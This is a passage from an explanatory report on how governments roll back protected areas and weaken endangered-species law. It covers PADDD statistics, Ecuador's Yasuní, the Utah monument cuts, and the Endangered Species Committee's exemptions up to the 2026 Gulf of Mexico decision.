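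Other features of the count lower the total. Bolivia allows extraction in some protected areas from the day it creates them, so an oil permit in a Bolivian national park does not count as a rollback, and the country's rate is only 5 percent. PADDDtracker records a downgrading only if someone finds an explicit statement that the law now permits more; a new management plan that leaves out an old ban is not enough. The count also omits reserves that run out of money. In the United Kingdom, 28 percent of the land is protected on paper, but a coalition of wildlife organizations estimates that less than 6 percent is effectively conserved, according to the University of Kent.

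A count of enacted rollbacks also leaves out failed attempts. Golden Kroner and colleagues found at least 737 American proposals between 1944 and 2017, most of them since 2000 and nearly all of those for industrial development. Opponents of drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska defeated 114 proposals to allow it over 30 years, but Congress approved the next one in 2017. Defenders of a reserve have to win every time, so even a very good chance of winning each contest gives limited security over a long period.

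### Whether cost is the cause

The recorded cause of a rollback is the activity it newly allowed, so it does not show whether protection had become more expensive. A list of rollbacks also leaves out the reserves that kept their protection even though they sat on equally good copper deposits. To find out whether cost matters, researchers have to compare the areas that lost protection with those that kept it.

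In *Why do we lose protected areas?* (2016), Symes, Rao and colleagues examined 342 losses of protection in 44 tropical and subtropical countries over 110 years. Larger protected areas were more likely to lose protection, and size and local population density each strengthened the other's effect. The pattern held when the researchers allowed for missing records of small or remote reserves. They infer an economic motive, because larger areas have higher opportunity costs on average.

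This argument is weakest where it infers cost from size. A large park is harder to guard, and a planned road is more likely to run into it because it takes up more of the map. In *What Drives the Erasure of Protected Areas?*, Keles, Delacote and colleagues (2020) also found that larger reserves were at greater risk, in the Brazilian Amazon, but they attribute this to enforcement. The same pattern therefore supports two explanations, and only one is about the value of what people gave up.

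Keles and colleagues come closer to measuring cost by using travel data. They studied only downsizings and degazettements between 2006 and 2015, and found a higher risk nearer to roads and cities. Cheaper transport makes logging and farming more profitable, as the new road did in the earlier valley example. But easier travel also affects how well the authorities can enforce the rules, so the two influences are hard to separate here too. A stronger test would be to follow the same reserves as the price of gold rises or a new road opens nearby, and check whether rollbacks become more frequent.

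Keles and colleagues found that reserves that had already lost much of their forest were more likely to shrink or disappear. Tesfaw and colleagues had reported the same for the state of Rondônia in 2018, and two of them, Rodrigo Medeiros and Mike Mascia, discussed the result with Bertazzo (2018) in *Deforested areas in the Amazon vulnerable to loss of legal protections*.

Rondônia abolished protected areas in two waves. The main reason in 2010 was hydropower, including the Jirau dam, and in 2014 it was settlers who had moved into the reserves. The state tended to abolish damaged reserves and leave intact ones alone or even strengthen them. Mascia infers that development and conservation interests were bargaining, and that conservationists gave up the places with the least left to save. Mascia argues that a state concerned only with development would have released whatever land suited a dam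 or a farm, regardless of its condition, while one concerned only with conservation would have released nothing.

This complicates the idea that a government keeps its promise until doing so becomes too expensive. Under the rule *v* > *c*, a reserve can fail because *c* has risen or because *v* has fallen, and clearing the forest lowers *v*. Economic pressure was still a major cause in Rondônia, because it gave people a reason to clear the land. But enforcement failed first, and the law changed later, when conservationists had less reason to defend it. Mascia adds that one rollback may make the next easier, until conservationists are left moving protection to wherever intact forest remains. The data from Rondônia do not test whether this will happen.

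Together, the comparisons make it likely that the chance of profit raises the risk of a rollback, but they don't establish a threshold at which governments usually give in. They also include too few expensive reserves because, as Keles and colleagues note, opposition pushes new reserves toward land with little commercial value.

### What happens to the forest afterwards

*Tropical deforestation and carbon emissions from protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement* (Forrest and colleagues, 2015) documents 174 enacted rollbacks of legal protection in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Malaysia and Peru, and examines whether they affected deforestation. Where the data allowed a comparison, forest that had lost some or all of its protection disappeared much faster than forest that was still protected, and slightly faster than forest that had never been protected.

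So people seem to treat the land like any other once the law lets them. But part of the gap may predate the rollbacks. If governments elsewhere release damaged land first, as Rondônia did, some of this forest was already exposed to logging and farming while the law still covered it. Yosemite shows a similar difference over a much longer period. The forests that Congress removed from the park are more fragmented today than those that kept their protection or later regained it.

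A government can try to offset a rollback by protecting another area, but Golden Kroner and colleagues found such offsets for only 5 percent of events. The National University of Singapore's *Inadequate compensation for lost or downgraded protected areas threatens global biodiversity* (2024) summarizes a study by Yan Yanyun, Roman Carrasco and their colleagues of 16 territories that had rolled back protection on land between 2011 and 2020. Only three (19 percent) had created dedicated offsets. When the team counted every new protected area, whatever its purpose, 63 percent of the territories had made up for the lost area.

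The results for wildlife were much poorer. Only 33 percent of territories had restored adequate coverage for threatened mammals, 31 percent for birds and 20 percent for amphibians. A government can replace a protected wet forest with a desert of the same size and keep its total protected area unchanged, even if the forest was the only reserve for some frogs. This matters for any promise to preserve a particular species, because whoever made it could maintain their overall effort and still fail to protect that species.

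### Oil and minerals under protected ground

Statistics on size and roads can only suggest why an area lost protection. The conflict between protection and revenue is easier to see with oil and minerals, because a government usually knows roughly what it gives up by keeping the protection.

In 2007 Oman's government cut the size of its Arabian Oryx Sanctuary by 90 percent. The UNESCO World Heritage Committee removed the sanctuary from its list that year, the first time it had removed any site, and objected both to the reduction and to Oman's plans to prospect for oil and gas. Oil may have been the deciding factor, but poaching had already reduced the herd from about 450 animals in 1996 to 65, with around four breeding pairs. As in Rondônia, the place had lost much of what made it worth protecting before the law changed, which left less reason to oppose the cut.

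Ecuador tried to get other countries to pay the cost. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if foreign donors contributed $3.6 billion, about half of the expected revenue. By August 2013 they had paid about $13 million, less than half a percent of what he had asked for. Correa withdrew the offer, the National Assembly approved drilling, and a state oil company, Petroamazonas, began pumping in 2016.

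Ten years after the offer failed, about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose in an August 2023 referendum to stop drilling in these fields anyway, giving up roughly an eighth of the country's oil output. Petroecuador, the state company that had absorbed Petroamazonas in 2021, put the loss at $13.8 billion over twenty years. That is about $40 a year for each of the country's 18 million people, a noticeable sum at Ecuador's income level, so voters did accept a high cost.

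The Constitutional Court had allowed one year to wind down production, but the government closed the first well only in August 2024 and planned to take about five years to close the rest. In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Ecuador to carry out the result of the vote. The park's fate has thus depended on which Ecuadorians made the final decision and on how quickly officials who disliked that decision would act on it.

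In 2006, the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo granted an oil concession over part of Virunga National Park. Exploration there stopped in 2014, but according to PADDDtracker, a new hydrocarbon law a year later made exploration possible in all the country's protected areas.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has held much better. It is part of the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in Madrid in 1991 and in force since 1998. Article 7 forbids any activity relating to mineral resources other than scientific research, and the ban has no expiry date. Until 2048, the states with voting rights under the treaty can change it only unanimously. After that, any of them can call a conference to review the protocol, but lifting the ban would still require binding rules on mining to replace it. However, if the parties adopt an amendment after such a conference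 and it has not taken effect within three years, a state may leave the protocol.

These strong rules have held, but they have hardly been tested by cost. Ice covers about 98 percent of Antarctica, and nobody has found a deposit there that would be profitable to mine. The signatories did give up the option of future mining. They had negotiated a convention in 1988 that would have permitted it under regulation, but Australia and France refused to go ahead with it. Still, no company had to close a mine, and no town lost jobs. Antarctica is good evidence that rival states can agree on strict protection when it costs them little. If melting ice or better machinery makes mining there profitable, the rules will come under the kind of pressure Yasuní has faced since 2007.

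### American monuments and marine reserves in 2025 and 2026

PADDDtracker's published totals stop at 2020, and the United States has since made some of the largest rollbacks on record. Most of them concern national monuments. The Antiquities Act of 1906 lets a president protect historic sites and objects of scientific interest on federal land or in federal waters by proclamation, without a vote in Congress.

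President Donald Trump opened the Pacific Remote Islands marine monument to commercial fishing in April 2025. Terra Daily's *Trump reinstates commercial fishing in protected Pacific waters* reports that George W. Bush created the monument in 2009 and Barack Obama later enlarged it. Trump also opened a monument off the Atlantic coast in February 2026 and parts of three more in the Pacific that June. The June proclamation alone affects about 1.3 million square kilometers, according to Mongabay's *US moves to allow commercial fishing in Pacific marine protected areas* (2026).

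That is more than the combined area of all the earlier marine rollbacks researchers had found. *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement (PADDD) in marine protected areas* (Albrecht, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports 43 rollbacks in six countries, most of them in Australia, covering about 1.2 million square kilometers in total. Industrial uses accounted for 79 percent of them.

The stated reasons for the June decision are mostly economic. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Commercial Fishing in the Pacific* (2026) argues that the closures cost American jobs, raised the price of seafood and made the country depend on imports. It also argues that the closures were unnecessary because many of the fish migrate long distances and other laws already protect them. Conservationists reply that longlines and huge nets also catch turtles, sharks and seabirds,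 some of which live nowhere else.

On land, two national monuments in Utah come close to a natural experiment, because their legal protection changed while their mineral deposits did not. Bears Ears has uranium, and Grand Staircase-Escalante has large coal reserves.

| Year | President | Bears Ears (km²) | Grand Staircase-Escalante (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Bill Clinton | – | 6,900 |
| 2016 | Barack Obama | 5,500 | 7,600 |
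| 2017 | Donald Trump | 920 | 4,100 |
| 2021 | Joe Biden | 5,500 | 7,600 |
| 2026 | Donald Trump | 490 | 730 |

The cuts of July 2026 removed about 11,900 square kilometers from the two monuments. Golden Kroner and colleagues found that the federal government had removed a total of 15,555 square kilometers from its protected areas on land between 1892 and 2017. More than half of that came from Trump's first cuts to the same two monuments, which Biden reversed four years later.

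Trump does cite the rising cost of protection. In the White House's *Modifying the Grand Staircase-Escalante National Monument* (2026), he argues that the country needs to reduce its reliance on foreign minerals more than it did in 2017, and that he must therefore release land he kept in the monument then. He lists fifteen minerals but gives no quantity or price for any. He also gives reasons that have little to do with mining. He considers many of the monument's features too common to qualify under the Antiquities Act, and the land agency's budget too small for such a large area.

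The timing suggests that the choice of president mattered more than any change in the land's value. Clinton created Grand Staircase-Escalante partly to prevent coal mining, so he knew that protecting it meant giving up the coal. Biden restored both monuments in 2021 with the uranium and coal still under them. The cost of protection may well have risen since 2017, but the boundaries have changed after presidential elections. Utah's state government also opposed both monuments for years because it wanted the coal and uranium available for development, as ABC News' *Trump reduces size of 2 national monuments in Utah* (2026) reports. Even when protection seems to cost the country as a whole little, a governor and a congressional delegation may still oppose it.

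The land excluded by the cuts keeps some protection, so the figures in the table somewhat overstate the loss. Supporters of the cuts, including the State of Utah (2026), point out that the land is still public and that other federal and state laws apply to it. More than 3,200 square kilometers of Grand Staircase-Escalante are wilderness study areas, which the land agency must keep fit for Congress to designate as wilderness. But the proclamations opened excluded land to new mining claims after 60 days, subject to existing restrictions. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that is suing the government, alleges that companies have already staked some claims, as they did after the first cuts.

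The law is unsettled on whether a president may do this at all. A government legal opinion in 2025 concluded that a president may remove land that does not deserve the Act's protection, according to News From The States. David Henkin, a lawyer at Earthjustice, told Mongabay that the Act is "a one-way ratchet", under which presidents can protect land and only Congress can release it. On the government's reading, a monument lasts only as long as successive presidents want it to, while Henkin's reading would make the law much stronger than recent practice suggests. Following IUCN's advice that legislatures should create protected areas would have avoided this weakness, though the Arctic refuge shows that a legislature can also reverse its decisions.

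Arizona's legislature has also challenged a monument near the Grand Canyon in court, so far without success. A federal appeals court threw out the case in April 2026. The Native American Rights Fund, which represents tribes in such cases, reports that the judges found the alleged injuries speculative and said the legislature could not claim them for the state. The ruling leaves the monument intact, but because it was based on who may sue, it did not settle whether a later president could shrink the monument.

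The Utah cases may answer that. On October 13, 2026, Judge Tanya Chutkan revived the lawsuits that environmental groups and tribes had brought over the 2017 cuts (Knox, 2026, *Judge reopens lawsuits challenging cuts of Bears Ears, Grand Staircase-Escalante*). The government must now give 48 hours' notice before any work that disturbs the ground on the excluded land. Five tribes filed two more suits on November 18 (Abourezk, 2026, *Tribes sue Trump administration over efforts to shrink Utah national monuments*). They are also challenging Trump's decision to disband the Bears Ears Commission, through which tribes had helped manage the monument.

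## When the US Endangered Species Act stood in the way of costly projects

An American president can shrink a national monument by proclamation, at least until a court rules otherwise, but abandoning a listed species is harder. Under the Endangered Species Act, citizens can sue a federal agency that goes ahead with a project likely to jeopardize one, and the Endangered Species Committee has granted only three exemptions in nearly fifty years. The small number of exemptions is weaker evidence than it seems that strict law withstands high costs, because the law rarely blocks a project. In the few cases where it did, the outcome depended surprisingly little on how much money was at stake.

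### A small fish and a nearly finished dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found the snail darter, a previously unknown fish about three inches long, in the stretch of river the dam would flood. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 1975, when the dam was already well over half built.

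Hiram Hill, a law student, and several others sued TVA. In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled for them, six to three, in *TVA v. Hill*. Chief Justice Warren Burger admitted that it might seem curious to stop a nearly finished dam, on which Congress had spent more than $100 million, for the sake of some small fish. But he found no exception in the Act for expensive or nearly finished projects, and concluded that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost". TVA pointed out that Congress had kept funding the dam after the listing, but the Court refused to treat that funding as a repeal of the Act.

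In terms of the rule *v* > *c*, the Court held that the law set no limit on *c*. Few people value a small fish that highly, and members of Congress had probably not pictured such a case when they voted for the Act. Justice Lewis Powell thought the result absurd and predicted in dissent that Congress would change the law, which it did within five months.

### How the Endangered Species Committee works

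Congress left the ban in place and created a committee that could make exceptions to it. The ordinary route to an exemption opens only after consultation has failed to resolve the conflict. As the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes it, the process then runs as follows:

1. The federal agency behind the project, the governor of the state concerned or a company that needs a permit applies for an exemption.
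2. Within 20 days, the secretary of the interior or of commerce checks that the applicant consulted in good faith, carried out any required biological assessment and made no irreversible commitment to the project in the meantime.
3. The secretary holds a hearing and writes a report on the alternatives, the importance of the project and possible safeguards. The secretary of state can end the process by certifying that an exemption would violate a treaty or other international obligation.
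4. The Committee votes. Its permanent members are the secretaries of agriculture, the army and the interior, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The affected states have representatives too, who share one vote. An exemption needs five of the seven votes.
5. If the Committee grants the exemption, it also orders safeguards to reduce the harm to the species.

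Before voting for an exemption, the Committee must find that no reasonable alternative exists, that the project is in the public interest and matters to a whole region or the nation, and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species. Cost can therefore be considered again, but only at the end of a long public procedure. The check on irreversible commitments rules out TVA's strongest argument, because an agency can no longer build most of a dam during consultation and then cite the money it has spent as a reason to finish it.

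Section 7(j) of the Act provides a much shorter route. If the secretary of defense finds that an exemption is necessary for national security, the Committee "shall grant" it. The Act does not define national security or specify what evidence the secretary needs. The members still have to meet and vote, but they cannot refuse the exemption. Nobody used this route before 2026, so no court had ruled on whether the application, the hearing and the report are still required. A separate provision lets the president exempt certain repairs to public facilities after a disaster, and no president has used it.

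### The first three decisions

*When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (Kranz, 2026) describes the Committee's first case, the Tellico Dam. Congress was so eager for an answer that it passed a provision to exempt the dam automatically if the Committee missed its deadline. The Committee met in early 1979 and unanimously refused the exemption.

Its reasons were largely economic. Charles Schultze, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, observed that the dam was 95 percent complete and that finishing it still would not pay. By his calculation, the cost of finishing and running the dam, plus the value of the land it would submerge, exceeded the benefits still to come, so protecting the fish would save the country money. The calculation left out the $100 million that had troubled the Supreme Court, because TVA had already spent it and could not get most of it back by flooding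 the valley.

Congress approved the dam anyway. In June 1979 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added an exemption for it to a spending bill, and the House accepted this in less than a minute without hearing the text read aloud. The Senate agreed by 48 votes to 44. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill in September, and TVA closed the gates two months later. The fish survived in another river where biologists had moved some, and biologists later found more populations elsewhere. The Fish and Wildlife Service took the species off the list in 2022.

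So the best-known defeat of the Endangered Species Act came in a case where, by the government's own analysis, protection cost the country nothing. The dam's supporters were concentrated in one state and wanted it badly, much like Utah's officials in the dispute over the monuments. The opponents had a Supreme Court judgment and a unanimous Committee decision on their side, but Congress overrode both with one paragraph in a budget bill.

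The Committee decided its second case at about the same time, granting an exemption for the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which would hold back water for a coal-fired power station. The Fish and Wildlife Service feared that the reduced flow would damage habitat along the Platte River in Nebraska, where whooping cranes rest during their migration. The power companies, the state of Nebraska and conservation groups had already negotiated a settlement under which the companies would limit their water use and pay $7.5 million into a trust to maintain the cranes' habitat. The Committee made its exemption conditional on these terms.

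The payment was less than 1 percent of what the power project cost. The wild flock that uses the Platte had about 75 birds at the time and now has more than 500. Many other measures helped the cranes, so the trust does not account for all of that growth, but the exemption clearly did not drive them extinct. The exemption resembled an ordinary consultation that ended in a compromise more than a decision to sacrifice a species.

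The third case, in Oregon, involved a real sacrifice. The Bureau of Land Management, which controls large federal forests there, planned a program of timber sales in 1990. The Fish and Wildlife Service found that 52 of the sales would jeopardize the northern spotted owl, and the bureau sought exemptions for 44 of them. In May 1992, after more than seven months of notices and hearings, the Committee exempted 13 by a vote of five to two, with five votes being the minimum needed for an exemption.

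Environmental groups challenged the exemption in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, alleging that White House staff had privately pressed Committee members to vote for it. In 1993 the court ruled that such contacts would be illegal and ordered a hearing to find out whether they had taken place. As Kranz recounts, the judges reasoned that public hearings would mean little if members could decide based on "private conversations and secret talking points". By then Bill Clinton was president, and the bureau withdrew the sales instead of defending them, so nobody used the exemption.

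The Ninth Circuit never ruled on whether the exemption was justified. The procedural dispute protected the owl by delaying the sales until a government that no longer wanted them took office. If the bureau had been able to sell the timber the day after the vote, the same ruling would have come too late to save those trees.

### The spotted owl and the decline of federal logging

The 13 sales were a small part of a larger conflict. The northern spotted owl nests mainly in old conifer forests along the Pacific coast, which also held some of the most valuable timber in the country. In 1987 the Fish and Wildlife Service declined to list the owl. A federal judge found that decision unjustified, and the agency listed the owl as threatened in 1990.

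The following year William Dwyer, a federal judge in Seattle, stopped most new timber sales in the owl's habitat on national forests. He relied mainly on the National Forest Management Act, which required the Forest Service to maintain viable populations of native animals, so the Endangered Species Act was only partly responsible for the owl's protection. The Clinton administration ended the deadlock in 1994 with the Northwest Forest Plan, which placed most of the remaining old forest on federal land in reserves or under other strict limits.

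In the 1980s loggers had cut about 4.5 billion board feet a year on federal land within the owl's range. (A board foot is a piece of wood one foot square and one inch thick.) In the decade after the plan they cut well under 1 billion a year. No other case under American species law has imposed such a large and lasting loss on an established industry. Mills closed, and counties that had depended on a share of federal timber revenue lost much of their income. The number of jobs lost to the owl's protection is disputed, since new machinery and competition from other regions were already reducing employment.

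Politicians tried to reverse these protections. In 1995 Congress attached a rider to a spending bill that suspended environmental laws for some logging, including some old timber sales in Oregon and Washington, until the end of 1996. But the reserves survived, and logging never returned to its earlier level. Reversing the whole policy would have required a new law or a new plan that could survive lawsuits. Congress also reduced opposition by replacing some of the counties' lost revenue, which was more compensation than most households around Madagascar's rainforest received.

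The owl has nevertheless continued to decline. Franklin, Dugger and colleagues (2021), in *Range-wide declines of northern spotted owl populations in the Pacific Northwest*, combined decades of data from 11 study areas. Numbers were falling by 2 to 9 percent a year in all of them. In seven areas, no more than 35 percent of the 1995 population remained. The main cause was the barred owl, a larger and more aggressive relative that has spread west across the continent and drives spotted owls from their territories.

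A population that declines by 5 percent a year halves in about 14 years, even if nobody cuts down another tree. Franklin and colleagues conclude that the spotted owl needs both its old forest and relief from its competitor, the barred owl. In 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. The forest protections probably gave the spotted owl more time, but saving it may require killing large numbers of another bird, which nobody was debating when the logging stopped.

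### The Gulf of Mexico exemption

After the timber case, the Committee did not meet for more than thirty years. Its next decision covered almost an entire industry, the production of oil and gas in the federal waters of the Gulf of Mexico.

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf, and the National Marine Fisheries Service estimated in 2022 that 51 were left. In May 2025 the agency found in a formal opinion that oil and gas activities were likely to jeopardize the whale, mainly because ships could strike and kill it. The agency also offered an alternative that let the industry continue while it developed technology to prevent collisions. Companies that followed the opinion could not be prosecuted for harming listed animals within its limits.

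Environmental groups challenged this opinion in a Maryland court because they thought the agency had underestimated the danger to wildlife, while Louisiana and the oil industry sued in Louisiana because they thought it had exaggerated the danger. The Louisiana judge sided with the state and the industry and ordered the agency to revise the opinion, but left it in force in the meantime.

On March 13, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared an exemption necessary for national security. He argued that a court might strike down the opinion on which the Gulf's production depended. The companies would then lose their legal protection and might have to stop work, which would disrupt fuel supplies to the armed forces, raise energy prices and benefit adversaries such as Iran and Russia. Some military bases get their fuel directly from refineries on the Gulf. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported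 that the request came during a series of oil shocks.

Hegseth acknowledged that no halt was under way but argued that he should remove the threat before it materialized, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*. He also argued that lawsuits were already harming the industry by making long-term planning difficult, citing one trade press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit.

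The Committee met on March 31 and unanimously approved the exemption, 18 days after Hegseth's finding. The members read prepared statements, and most took the view that the law gave them no discretion to refuse. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chairs the Committee, said afterwards that Gulf energy must not be "held hostage by ongoing litigation", according to Legal Newsline.

The Gulf exemption is far broader than the earlier ones, which covered one dam (Grayrocks) and 13 timber sales in Oregon. According to the Congressional Research Service, it applies to all current leases and to new ones issued through 2029. It is based on opinions that cover activities over the projected 40-year life of a lease, so it could still apply in the late 2060s.

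The exemption does not remove every safeguard. The Committee ordered agencies to keep following the protective measures in the existing opinions, including steps to avoid hitting whales, and the Marine Mammal Protection Act, a separate law, still applies. In April the National Marine Fisheries Service said that federal rules continued to protect endangered species in the Gulf, but *What ‘God Squad’ exemption?* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that some environmentalists did not know which protections remained. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, if section 7 of the Endangered Species Act no longer applies to these activities, it is unclear whether anyone could use it to enforce the measures the Committee ordered.

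Critics say there was no conflict to resolve. According to Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, officials had not denied any permits or rejected any development plans in the Gulf because of the Act. In a complaint on behalf of several groups, Earthjustice adds that production was at record levels with the protections in place. Martha Collins, the director of Healthy Gulf, a conservation group in New Orleans, pointed out that no government had claimed this exemption during much larger wars or after the September 11 attacks.

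The government's fear had some basis. In August 2024 the court in Maryland had struck down the previous opinion, issued in 2020, and the industry warned that a gap before the next one could halt or seriously slow all operations in the Gulf. But in this case, the only one in which the danger arose, the court postponed the effect of its ruling, first to December and then to May 2025, which gave the agency enough time to issue the new opinion.

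Under the ordinary procedure, the application would probably have failed at the first test, because the wildlife agency had already identified a reasonable alternative. By using section 7(j), the government avoided having to show that protecting the whales was incompatible with extracting the oil. It gave up legal protection for a species with 51 members to avoid the risk of a large future cost, although the current cost was small. An agent that acts this way may abandon a weaker species even when protecting it takes few resources, if it believes that protection might take many more later.

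### The lawsuits over the exemption

The exemption quickly ended both lawsuits over the whale opinion. In late April the Louisiana judge, James Cain, withdrew his order to revise the opinion (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action*, 2026). In late June Judge Deborah Boardman dismissed the environmental groups' case in Maryland as moot, meaning no live dispute remained. She ruled from the bench and had not yet explained her decision in writing when Farah reported it (*Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026). Neither court will now decide whether the agency underestimated or exaggerated the danger to the whale.

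Opponents had meanwhile challenged the exemption itself. The Center for Biological Diversity sued before the Committee met, but Judge Rudolph Contreras in Washington, DC, refused to block the meeting. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and a coalition led by Healthy Gulf filed their own suits soon after the vote. They argued that the Committee may act only after the wildlife agency has found an unavoidable conflict between a project and a species, and that Hegseth's finding was speculative.

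In June the Justice Department's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) asked the court to dismiss NRDC's case on the ground that only appeals courts may review an exemption. NRDC (2026) replied that no plausible reading of the Act sends challenges to this exemption straight to an appeals court.

The district court accepted the government's argument and dismissed challenges to the exemption on November 16, 20 and 23, 2026. In the last of these cases, *Healthy Gulf v. Burgum*, Judge Contreras held that Congress had assigned such disputes to the appeals courts, even those alleging that the Committee skipped required procedures. The ruling does not decide whether the exemption is lawful (*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, 2026).

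That question is now before the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. NRDC petitioned the appeals court in Washington on April 3, and an industry group, the American Energy Association, petitioned the Fifth Circuit on April 13. When petitions reach two appeals courts within ten days of an agency's order, a clerk chooses between them at random, which is how the Fifth Circuit got the case.

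Conservation groups objected that the Committee had issued its order on March 31, which would have made the industry's petition three days late and kept the case in Washington. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration of Consolidation Order* rejected the objection on June 5. The judges called the timing "something of a close call" but counted from April 3, when the government published the Committee's order. By the end of November 2026, no court had ruled on whether the exemption was legal.

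Delay helped the owl in the Oregon case because the trees remained standing during the litigation. The Gulf exemption took effect at once and remains in force while the case goes on, so delay there helps the oil industry. The Committee may also be busier from now on, since President Trump has directed it to meet every quarter, according to NRDC. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that future governments could also use the national security route for water projects or fisheries.

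### Why exemptions are so rare

The Committee decided three cases before 2026 and received three other applications between 1979 and 1986, which the applicants withdrew. That makes six attempts to use the ordinary process in almost half a century. Perhaps the law is so strict and the procedure so demanding that developers give up, or perhaps they hardly ever need an exemption.

The best evidence supports the second explanation. In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act*, Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li (2015) examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. The agency settled 81,461 of them informally, without a full opinion. Only two of the 6,829 formal consultations ended in a finding of jeopardy, and neither finding stopped a project or forced extensive changes to it.

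Malcom and Li both worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group with an interest in showing that the Act does little harm to business. But they used the agency's own records, and the Congressional Research Service also concludes that exemptions are rare because few conflicts go unresolved. The main gap in their data is the National Marine Fisheries Service, which keeps separate records and wrote the opinion on Rice's whale.

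The rules help explain the result. Any alternative that the wildlife agency proposes after finding jeopardy must be "economically and technologically feasible", so one that would ruin the project does not qualify. The Supreme Court ruled in *TVA v. Hill* that cost could not be weighed against a species, but the agency considers cost from the start when it looks for alternatives. The Act's strictness therefore matters only for projects that cannot avoid jeopardy at a bearable cost.

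The small number of jeopardy findings could be good news for wildlife, because the ban may change projects before the agency issues a formal finding. Developers know that the review is coming, so they may move a road or replant a marsh before they apply, and the agency can ask for more changes in informal talks. If that is what happened, though, the changes were mostly ones that developers could afford.

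The numbers could also mean that officials avoid unwelcome findings. Around 1990 the Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy in 52 timber sales in a single program. From 2008 to 2015 it reached that conclusion twice nationwide. Projects may have become much less harmful, or the agency may have learned how much trouble such a finding causes. Researchers would need to compare the first draft of each project with the version the agency approved and follow what happened to the species, because a tally of outcomes can't distinguish between these explanations.

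Even when agencies review projects honestly, they can miss a gradual loss. Suppose that each of a hundred projects destroys half a percent of a frog species' original habitat. Each project alone may not threaten the species' existence, but together they destroy half its habitat. The agencies are supposed to count earlier damage when they review a new project, but no single developer causes enough of the loss to make refusal an obvious choice. The species could lose most of its range without anyone asking the Committee for an exemption.

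The small number of exemptions is therefore poor evidence that Americans will protect species whatever the cost. Nor do the individual cases show that protection gives way once it costs more than a certain amount. Congress had the snail darter's river flooded even though finishing the dam was a bad investment, and the government exempted the Gulf oil industry when it was already producing at record levels. The owl's forests stayed protected even though this ended most federal logging in the region. Part of the difference is how many people had to agree to remove the protection. The owl's opponents needed a new act of Congress or a new forest plan that would survive in court, while in the Gulf a finding by the secretary of defense was enough.

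## Weakening species law without an exemption

An exemption names the projects that may harm a species, so opponents know what to challenge. A government can also weaken species law while publicly affirming it, either by defining one of the law's terms more narrowly or by removing one kind of animal from its coverage. The United States did both in 2026, and the European Union and Australia made comparable changes in 2025. Cost was a motive in all these cases, though officials did not always say so, and for wolves they could also cite a real recovery.

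### What counted as harm

The Endangered Species Act defines "take" with ten verbs: harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture and collect. Most of them describe what a hunter or collector does to an animal. "Harm" is vaguer, and Congress left it undefined.

In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service issued a regulation that defined harm to include serious damage to an animal's environment. It had first proposed to put such damage under "harass" and moved it to "harm" with little explanation, according to *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026), the Federal Register notice that repealed the definition. The 1975 wording could have banned damage to habitat even where no animal was hurt, so in 1981 the agency narrowed harm to "an act which actually kills or injures wildlife". Changing a habitat counted if it killed or injured wildlife by seriously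 disrupting essential behavior such as breeding, feeding or sheltering. The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a similar definition in 1999.

The rule seldom worked as an absolute ban. Since 1982 companies have been able to apply for permits for projects that would incidentally kill or injure listed animals. The company has to limit and offset the damage, and the project must not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery. For example, a timber company might log part of its forest and leave the rest as owl habitat. In practice the definition made damaging habitat more expensive, and it mattered most on private land, where no federal agency was involved and consultation did not apply. *Agencies Rescind “Harm” Definition* (2026), a post on the law blog Endangered Species Law and Policy, calls the definition the primary means by which the Act affects private activities.

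Landowners, logging companies and families who depended on the timber trade challenged the definition of "harm", because protecting the spotted owl and the red-cockaded woodpecker was costing them income. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home*. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned for the majority that "harm" in ordinary English covers indirect injury, and that otherwise the word would add almost nothing to the other nine verbs. The 1982 permits supported this reading, since Congress would hardly have created permits for accidental take if only deliberate acts were illegal.

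Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that to take a wild animal had always meant to kill or capture it, and that "harm", like the words listed with it, should mean an act aimed at a particular animal. He also objected to the cost, which could fall on "the simplest farmer who finds his land conscripted to national zoological use".

The majority only had to decide whether the agency's reading was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts at the time accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, added that the agency remained free to narrow the definition later. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, and courts now decide for themselves which reading of a law is best.

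### The repeal of 2026

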